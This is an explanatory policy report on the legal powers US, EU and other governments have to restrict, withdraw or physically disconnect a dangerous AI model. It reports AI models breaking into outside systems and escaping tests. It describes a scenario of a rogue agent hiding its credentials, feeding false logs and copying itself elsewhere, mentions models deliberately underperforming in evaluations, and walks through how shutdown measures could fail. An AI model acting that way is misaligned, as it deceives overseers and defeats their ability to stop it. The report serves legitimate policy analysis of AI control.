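The shutdown was fast largely because of Anthropic. The government knew whom to call, and Anthropic was an American company with staff and assets that US authorities could reach. It wanted to obey the law even when it thought the order was mistaken. It also controlled access to the only known copies of the models. Fable was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, but Anthropic could withdraw it from all of them.

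A letter like this would have much less effect on a model whose weights were already public. The regulations exempt software that its makers have widely published, and there would be no central service to shut down. The letter also gave Commerce no control over other developers. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the capability described in Amazon's report could have got it that night from Kimi K2.7, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, was free to keep offering.

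An export order may not stop the danger, even if the developer complies. Commerce restricted who could use Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic could lawfully have kept both models running on its own American servers, with American staff. Restricting access makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker with an account, but closing customers' accounts might change very little if the model itself were acting on its own inside the company's network. The government would then need the developer to shut the model down voluntarily, or another legal power to force it to.

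A separate policy could slow cutoffs where the government is the customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects military missions if a supplier decides to withdraw its system, but a supplier that spotted a dangerous malfunction might also need an official's approval before switching the system off.

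### Export controls on rented chips

In November 2026 Commerce extended export controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet in data centres elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

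The rule has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because it applies to chips, and it is undisputed that export law can control them as physical items. Commerce therefore does not have to prove that renting time on a chip is an export. It can make the licence depend on how the data centre uses the chips.

This gives Commerce some influence over foreign data centres that an AI system might use, and gives their owners a reason to identify their customers. But the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what its software is doing. It would not be triggered by an AI agent renting machines through a company based in Ireland with no parent in a listed country, or by one that needed too little computing to count as significant.

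## Could the US government order networks or electricity cut off?

Export controls can cut off an AI model's foreign users while the model keeps running in its developer's data centre. To stop the model without the developer's help, the government would have to cut the data centre's internet connections or electricity, or make another company do so. Several federal laws give the president or a department some control over networks, industry and power supply. Congress wrote these laws for wars, shortages and blackouts, and they are poorly suited to stopping a runaway AI system.

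### Radio and wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the US law that comes closest to authorizing a network shutdown. Lawyers often call it section 606 because it is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606. It gives the president powers over radio and narrower powers over wire communications.

To use the radio power, the president must proclaim a national emergency, such as a war, a threatened war or a public disaster. Preserving US neutrality in a foreign war also counts. The president must also judge the step necessary for national security or defence. The government may then close any radio station, remove its equipment, or take the station over and compensate the owner.

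An AI system attacking hospitals would probably qualify as a national emergency, which the Act does not define. Mobile phone masts and satellite ground stations are radio stations, so the president could close a data centre's satellite link. But data centres send almost all their traffic through cables, and the power to close wire facilities requires "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The president may then close any facility for wire communication until six months after the war or threat ends. A model that escaped from an American company's test would not normally amount to a threat of war. The president would have a better case if the attacks seemed to come from a foreign government.

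Congress made this distinction deliberately. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), issued by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce on 18 December 1941, recommended extending the power to wire communications, but only for actual or threatened war. The radio power was already in use. President Roosevelt had issued an order on controlling radio stations on 10 December, and wartime regulators relied on the section for their authority, according to the magazine Reason. LawAI says the radio power has never been used, but that seems true only for computers.

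No court has decided whether the wire power covers the internet, and the question is disputed. The Act defines wire communication broadly, as sending signals by wire or cable, along with the related facilities and services. An internet carrier's cables and switches fit that definition well. In 2010, senators defending a cybersecurity bill that critics called an "internet kill switch" said section 706 already gave the president wider powers than their bill would. But Congress in 1942 had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. Opponents could also cite the Supreme Court's recent reluctance to find sweeping economic powers in old emergency laws, as in the 2026 tariff case.

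The argument for closing data centres under the radio power is weaker. LawAI points out that the section also covers any "device" that emits electromagnetic radiation within a very wide range of frequencies, which could arguably include most servers. If a court agreed, the president could close a data centre in any national emergency, even without a threat of war. However, the power to close such devices covers only those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was worried in 1951 about enemies navigating by American radio signals, and servers are no use for that. LawAI thinks the government is unlikely to use the section for AI.

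Even a valid order might be slow to carry out. The president has delegated these powers to the director of the White House science office, but must still make the proclamation first. The office would then have to contact every carrier serving the building. A company that wilfully refused would normally face a fine of at most $5,000, but its managers could go to prison for up to a year.

### Mobile networks

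Standard Operating Procedure 303 is a federal plan for shutting down mobile networks in a particular area. Officials and telephone companies agreed on it in 2006. The year before, after the London bombings, authorities had cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels because they feared that someone might set off a bomb by phone.

Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or a federal homeland security official asks a national coordinating centre for a shutdown. The centre's staff question the official to check that the request is genuine and necessary, and then notify the carriers. They follow a similar process to restore service.

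The questions are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested the procedure in 2012, a year after San Francisco's rail system had cut mobile service in its underground stations to disrupt a protest. The Department of Homeland Security withheld nearly all of it. A federal judge ordered its release in 2013 because the department had not identified anyone whom disclosure would endanger. In 2015 an appeals court in Washington reversed that decision, ruling that the department did not have to identify particular people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

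The department's main argument for secrecy was that someone who knew the questions could impersonate an official and trigger a shutdown, or interfere with a real one. An AI system that can imitate voices and write convincing messages makes this risk more serious. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the procedure works, or what law would compel a carrier that refused to cooperate. The procedure would be little use against an AI system in a data centre, which could keep communicating by cable while people nearby lost the ability to call an ambulance from a mobile phone.

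### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president intervene in private industry for national defence. Congress has repeatedly widened what counts as defence, and official guidance now includes responding to cyberattacks. LawAI wrote in 2024 that the Act's main powers were due to expire in September 2025, so they still apply only if Congress has renewed them.

Under the Act, the government can make a company fill certain orders before its other work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used this power to get masks and ventilators faster. It could also demand priority for its own computing jobs at a cloud company. If it ordered enough computing, the company might have to move a dangerous agent off its machines to make room. This would be an odd way to stop a program, because officials would have to buy capacity they did not need, and the company might make room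 by displacing a different customer.

The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which sounds more useful. LawAI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. It says this would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and its limits are uncertain. A judge might accept an order reserving machines for defence work, but would probably be more sceptical of an order to leave them idle.

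The Act is better suited to collecting information. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Biden administration used this power in 2023 to require reports from developers of powerful models. Officials could use it to find out in advance which data centres run which models, who operates them and whom to call at night. A subpoena sent after an AI agent had begun to spread would be much less useful.

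### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University studied whether officials could cut off a rogue AI's electricity. They set out six responses, each a fallback in case the earlier ones fail.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | Its developer or the company using it | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
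| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre operator | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
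| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computing abroad |

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm retrains a licensed model for hacking, beyond the developer's control. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's genuine billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs so everything looks normal.

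Colgan and colleagues chose this moderate case because officials facing a threat to civilisation might simply ignore the legal obstacles. That is plausible, although utility staff might still want to know who was giving the order and whether they would be liable. Presidents also cannot count on courts to approve actions taken without legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

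The upper steps could fail in four ways: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has turned the company's own monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved. The failures are therefore not independent, and multiplying their four small probabilities together would understate the chance that the last step is needed.

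The paper finds five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act. Finding the agent may be the hardest part. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could be in any of many smaller, less conspicuous buildings.

### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep running if they lose grid power. In July 2026, a group of them in northern Virginia abruptly disconnected from the grid and switched to their own supply, removing about 3 percent of electricity demand (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, cites Virginia's environment department on data centres that relied on backup power for several days after an outage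 at the station supplying them.

These incidents are good evidence that cutting the grid connection would not reliably stop an AI system. It might make matters worse by warning the system that someone was trying to shut it down. To cut the remaining power, officials would have to disable the generators and batteries or wait for the fuel to run out. Anyone who could get into the building to disable the generators could probably switch off the right servers instead, which would be quicker and do less damage.

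### What energy officials can order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the Energy Department's main emergency power over electricity. It lets the energy secretary act without a hearing when there is a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or equipment, or an emergency from "other causes". On 17 May 2026, PJM, which runs the grid from Washington to Chicago, asked for permission to make data centres rely on their own generators during a heatwave. The secretary agreed the next day in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). When PJM applied again on 1 September, the order came the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

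Orders like these switch data centres from the grid to backup generators so that they keep running. PJM could tell data centres to start their generators, but not to shut down their computers. Grid operators had not used the permission by the time Hoplamazian wrote, although in early July PJM had warned large customers to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. PJM's June request covered only sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026), and an AI agent could run at a much smaller site.

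Section 202(c) is a doubtful basis for a disconnection. It lets the secretary order temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", but it does not list stopping a delivery. During a shortage, the government could argue that sending power to homes requires taking it from someone else. That argument would be much harder to make when electricity is plentiful, even if a court accepted a rogue AI as one of the "other causes".

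A second power, section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better if the AI system is attacking the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order measures to protect essential electrical equipment, initially for up to 15 days. A malicious electronic attack qualifies, so the secretary might be able to order a utility to disconnect the building the attack came from, though lawyers could argue about whether software can act maliciously. The section would not cover an agent that was only robbing banks or disrupting hospitals.

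Utilities have little freedom to cut off customers on their own initiative. *Allocating Electricity* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that American electricity regulation rests on the idea that a utility must serve every customer in its territory. Utilities can usually disconnect a customer whose equipment is electrically dangerous, but an AI agent may be using safe wiring to do harm elsewhere. Grid operators can have some customers cut off to protect the grid from a wider collapse. The grid operator PJM said in August that it had no authority of its own to cut power to data centres and would need the states' cooperation, according to the technology site Slashdot.

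The remaining option is a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), which reports on the Brown paper, says a court could eventually order a disconnection, but perhaps not before the agent had copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the most realistic route if private companies refuse to act. In most cases, it would make more sense to ask a judge to order the facility's operator to shut down the machines than to order a utility to cut the power.

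### Texas

Texas has gone further than federal law in preparing to disconnect data centres. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that use at least 75 megawatts on the state's main grid. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment or procedures that let the utility reduce their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also require large customers with enough backup generation to run it or use less power, after reasonable notice. Some critical industrial sites are exempt.

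This arrangement would make any disconnection faster, because the utility has a tested way to reduce the supply and somebody to call. But ERCOT can use it only to protect the electricity system. A legislature could fairly easily allow its use against a dangerous AI system as well. The law would also need to cover backup generators, since a Texas data centre with its own supply could otherwise obey the order and keep computing.

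### Who else loses service

Cutting a large data centre's power suddenly can harm people who have no connection to it. When the Virginia data centres disconnected in July, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media. Power stations keep generating for a moment after demand drops, and the imbalance can damage equipment if operators cannot reduce the supply quickly enough, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). In a planned disconnection, the grid operator could reduce these risks by lowering the data centre's demand in stages, although this would give an AI agent more time to move.

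The data centre's other customers would also lose service. The Energy Department's summer orders exempted backup generators at hospitals, emergency call centres and water plants. A similar exemption in a shutdown order would protect a hospital's own building, but might not protect patient records it keeps on a rented server in the targeted data centre. Officials would need a list of the data centre's tenants to judge the damage, and probably only the operator has one.

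Disconnecting the network causes many of the same losses as cutting the electricity, but it leaves the machines intact and does not disturb the grid. If officials find every connection, it also cuts the agent off from its victims immediately, and backup generators don't help the agent. Disconnection is therefore usually better than a power cut when a system is doing its damage over the internet, though it is no easier legally.

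Cutting the power could still be justified if investigators had traced a destructive agent to one building, the operator would not or could not stop it, and the other tenants could tolerate an outage. The backup supply would have to be cut too. Colgan and colleagues add that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and issue an order. A building used by a single company would be the easiest case, especially if police were already there.

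## What can European regulators order, and how fast?

EU digital law lets regulators order the company behind a website, chatbot or AI model to change it, restrict it or take it off the European market, but it does not let them cut off a building's electricity. The Digital Services Act covers online services, the AI Act covers AI models and products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The GDPR has the least to do with dangerous AI, yet an Italian authority used it in 2023 to get ChatGPT taken offline in Italy within about a day.

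### The crisis mechanism

Article 36 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, give orders to the largest online platforms and search engines in a crisis. The act defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Its preamble gives wars, terrorism, earthquakes and pandemics as examples. An AI system attacking hospitals in several countries would probably qualify. The Commission would not have to show that anyone had broken the law or that a person was behind the attack, so this condition is easier to meet than the one for a US seizure warrant.

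The Commission can act only after the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recommends a decision by simple majority. The Commission chairs the Board, which must vote within 48 hours of a request from the chair, so an order within three days seems possible.

The order is fairly mild because the provider chooses the measures. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the Commission can require a provider to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, to find and apply "specific, effective and proportionate measures" against that contribution, and to report back. If the measures don't work, the Commission can consult the Board and require the provider to reconsider them, but it can't insist on a particular step, such as suspending the service. The order lasts at most three months, and the Commission can extend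 it by up to three more if the Board recommends this.

The Commission proposed the mechanism late in the negotiations over the Act, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The digital-rights group Access Now warned in its statement *Civil Society To EU* that the mechanism would allow "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression". The time limit and the provider's freedom to choose partly meet that objection, but they also make Article 36 weak against a provider that doesn't want to stop.

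The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 since it began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023. It had an obvious occasion to do so that October, when violent and false material spread online after Hamas attacked Israel, but it instead sent platforms ordinary requests for information and recommended that national governments coordinate their responses.

### Which AI services the mechanism covers

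Article 36 applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as very large. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, call it the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision, and it still seems to be the only one. AI tools inside other designated services, such as the chatbot Grok on the social network X, come under the rules for those services.

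ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, the newest of the 28 designated services, must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Article 36 is one of the extra obligations that start then, so the Commission probably could not use it against any standalone AI service in December 2026.

From January the Commission could use Article 36 against ChatGPT, but probably not against agents that other businesses build on OpenAI's models, or against a model OpenAI is testing internally. An agent running on a few rented servers, with no users, is clearly outside Article 36. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) expects many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission has supervised ChatGPT for some months.

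### Interim measures and blocked access

Article 70 is stronger because the Commission chooses the measure. In a case that could lead to a non-compliance decision against a very large platform, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. The order must have an end date, but the Commission can renew it. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties until it complies.

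The Commission came close to using Article 70 in April 2024 against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. On 22 April, the Commission opened a case and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards across the EU because it feared they were addictive, especially for children. It gave TikTok two days to respond, and TikTok suspended the rewards itself on the second day. The case is good evidence that the threat of an interim order can work quickly on a company with a lot to lose in Europe. But it was also an easy case because TikTok gave up only one feature of one app.

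Article 70 covers only harm to the platform's users. A chatbot that encouraged its users to hurt themselves would fit well. If an agent used the same service to hack into a hospital's systems, the victims would be patients who might never have opened the app, and the Commission would have to argue that users were in danger too.

Blocking a whole service takes much longer. Article 51(3) lets a national regulator ask a judge to restrict access temporarily, but only after it has exhausted its other powers under that article. The infringement must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, and must still be causing serious harm that no other EU or national power could prevent. The regulator must also have demanded an action plan from the company's management and found the response insufficient. Under Article 82, the Commission can ask the regulator in a very large platform's home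 country to start this process, after giving interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. A regulator acting on its own initiative must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment.

A block lasts four weeks, and the judge can allow extensions. Even a regulator acting quickly would probably need more than a month to get a block. Unlike Article 36, the procedure covers cloud hosts and other online intermediaries of any size, but the host must itself be breaking the Act. A host does not break it merely by renting a server to someone whose agent turns out to be dangerous. The procedure also requires a crime, which raises the same difficulty over intent as in the United States.

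### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to models regardless of how many users they have. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, bind any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

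Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it is complying with the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents national governments (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can then demand access to the model by a deadline. A regulation that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 specifies that access can include the model's weights and the machines that host it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, explains that this matters because testers who can only send questions to a model may not notice that it is deliberately underperforming.

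Evaluating a model is useful before an emergency but rather slow during one. Before the EU had these powers, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed only in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access, but it would still need time to understand the model after getting access.

Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Act defines recalling an AI system to include disabling its use, and the same presumably applies to a model.

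The Commission can ask a developer to fix a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for asking the developer to withdraw the model altogether. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first but doesn't have to. On paper, then, the Commission could request a withdrawal on the day it learned of the danger, though a court would probably still ask why a smaller measure would not have been enough.

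Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that ignores an Article 93 request can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer, and the July regulation gives the company at least 21 days to write that answer. In the meantime, a developer could keep its model on sale if it was confident of its legal position or expected to earn more than the fine.

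The "digital omnibus", a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left Articles 92, 93 and 101 unchanged, judging by the Commission's marked-up text. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI, among other changes.

### An urgent order with a doubtful basis

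The Commission gave itself a faster power in the same July regulation. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that its developer broke the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

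This fits an AI emergency better than Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, because the danger need not be to the model's users. The need for an infringement may not be a great obstacle, since if a powerful model starts attacking hospitals, it is natural to suspect that its developer did not properly assess or reduce the risk.

While the regulation was still a draft, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) argued that the Commission had no right to include this power. It said that the AI Act and the EU's general law on product safety checks allow interim measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. It also complained that developers would have no right to be heard first, and that an order might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

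The argument about legal basis is serious. The Commission relied on two provisions of the AI Act that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Ordering a model off the market seems to go beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to request the same result, so the regulation only adds an urgent version of that power. No court has settled the question, and a developer with a profitable model would have good reason to take it to court.

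Uuk supported the power, arguing that failures in AI models can spread very quickly, but criticised its limits. The Commission can use the power only before opening formal proceedings. Uuk called this restriction arbitrary because an investigation can take a long time and new dangers may appear during it. Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that the Commission can act against models already on sale. Neither point was changed in the final version.

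Enforcement is another weakness. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the reasons the Commission can fine a developer. Uuk noted that the AI Act mentions daily penalties without saying when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be, and the final regulation does not say either. The Commission could partly get around this by sending an Article 93 request with the interim order, since it can fine a company for ignoring the request.

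### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three outside organisations in similar circumstances. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August.

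Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises reporting from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

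Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after the first disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case or requested that anyone restrict a model.

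Those months are not a fair measure of how fast the Commission can act, because the break-ins were over before it had any power to enforce the Act, and a careful inquiry into past events takes time. But the Commission has struggled to get basic information, and it can't act within hours on an incident that it hears about weeks later. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

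### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The outcome of the inquiries may depend on an exemption for research. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The models that broke into other companies' systems did so during tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. On this view, the Commission supervises products, and an unreleased model is not yet a product. If the model does damage, other laws, such as those on hacking or negligence, may apply.

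The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. It can also point to its own guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which explains that a model normally counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a product on sale. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

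The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but it may still cover a test that ends inside a real company's computers. The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither developer planned to attack Hugging Face or anyone else. On this possible reading, the Act would strangely cover a careful real-world trial but exclude an accidental one.

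The Commission's case looks strongest if the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale, because the Commission could then argue that the break-in revealed a failure to assess a product's risks. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case is weakest for an experimental model that the developer never meant to release.

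Even if the Commission won this argument, it would not gain the power to shut a model down, because a model that has never been on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. The Commission could ask for safeguards, but only after evaluating the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these safeguards might include restricting the model's internet access until the developer fixed the problem. Pandit also pointed out that a developer could say it had shut down one model and switched to another.

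### Two Italian orders

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted much faster than this under the GDPR, a law from 2016. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data.

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

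The order did not mention switching off ChatGPT, but it had that effect in Italy because a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy on 31 March, the day the Garante announced its decision. ChatGPT kept running everywhere else, and people in Italy could still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, also stayed available. On 11 April, the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

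The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked two DeepSeek companies what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect.

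This order achieved less than the one against OpenAI. New users could no longer get the app from the Italian stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website remained reachable in Italy, at least at first. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model. The Garante could not have used the GDPR to recall copies people had already downloaded, and Article 93 of the AI Act would hardly have helped.

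These cases show that a single national authority can decide within days, and that a company which wants to stay in Europe will obey almost at once. They are less informative about an AI emergency, because the Garante was dealing with named companies and could rely on facts that anyone could check on their websites. Its power also applies only where personal data is involved, so it would cover an agent that was stealing medical records but not one that was only disabling power stations.

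The Garante might also have to work differently today. In 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU, so each national authority could act against it. OpenAI has since set up its European business in Ireland, so the Irish authority normally leads on complaints about it. Another country's authority can still take urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only on its own territory and for at most three months.

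### Emergency powers or market supervision?

The new EU rules are arguably emergency powers. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already restrict or recall dangerous models, and that the Commission should give it the staff and political backing to "act immediately". No article imposes a waiting period before a withdrawal request, and the July regulation allows urgent orders on prima facie evidence.

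Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that a credible warning about a model like Fable would have put European authorities under the same pressure as American ones. European law would have been more suitable in one respect, because Article 93 expressly covers withdrawing a model and US export-control law does not. However, the Commission could request withdrawal only from the EU market.

Withdrawing a model stops people in Europe from buying or using it, but the developer could still run it on its own machines, as it could under the US export-control letter. Most of the powers also require an infringement, a product on the market or a company that the Commission can fine.

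The Commission also has many other things to supervise. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover threats to fundamental rights as well as hacking and loss of control. That is good advice for a market regulator with a small staff, but an emergency service would have to drop everything else when a reported threat was real.

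The AI Act, at least, is better described as market supervision. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act has the trigger of an emergency power, but it lets the provider decide what to do. The interim order in the July regulation comes closest to an emergency power, but it has the weakest legal basis. Parliament and the national governments could fix this by writing the power into the AI Act, with a penalty for disobeying an order and a quick hearing after one is issued. They could also state whether the power covers a model that has never been released outside the laboratory.

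## How do other governments order services suspended?

Several governments can cut off a service without showing that its provider broke any rule, which the European Commission can rarely do. A British minister can have a telecoms company suspended immediately to protect the public. Australia's government can work directly on a company's computers as a last resort. India, Brazil and China also have fast powers, though many of these powers only block residents' access to a service and leave the service running.

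| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Communications Act, section 132 | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | A minister, through the regulator Ofcom | Immediate | The company can object afterwards |
| UK: Online Safety Act | An online service is breaking the Act and causing harm | A court, at Ofcom's request | Slow | The court considers the case first |
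| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Emergency that existing laws cannot handle | The government | As fast as lawyers can draft | Parliament, within seven days |
| India: blocking under section 69A | National security, public order and similar grounds | A senior civil servant | Immediate in an emergency | Officials, within 48 hours |
| India: telecom suspension | Public emergency or public safety | National or state home secretary | Immediate | Officials, within five days |
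| Australia: Part 3A | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | The home affairs minister | Hours, if urgent | An intelligence watchdog receives a copy |
| Brazil: the block of X | Defiance of court orders | A Supreme Court judge | About a day | Five judges, three days later |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Major incident threatening security or public order | The State Council, China's cabinet | No waiting period | None built into the power |

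### Disconnecting a network

Section 132 of the UK's *Communications Act 2003* lets a minister require Ofcom to order a company to suspend or restrict its service. The minister needs only reasonable grounds for believing that this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to health or safety. Ofcom can decide the details but cannot refuse. The order takes effect when the company receives it and has no time limit unless Ofcom sets one. Ofcom can also make the company compensate its customers, even for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". A company that keeps operating while suspended commits an offence under section 133.

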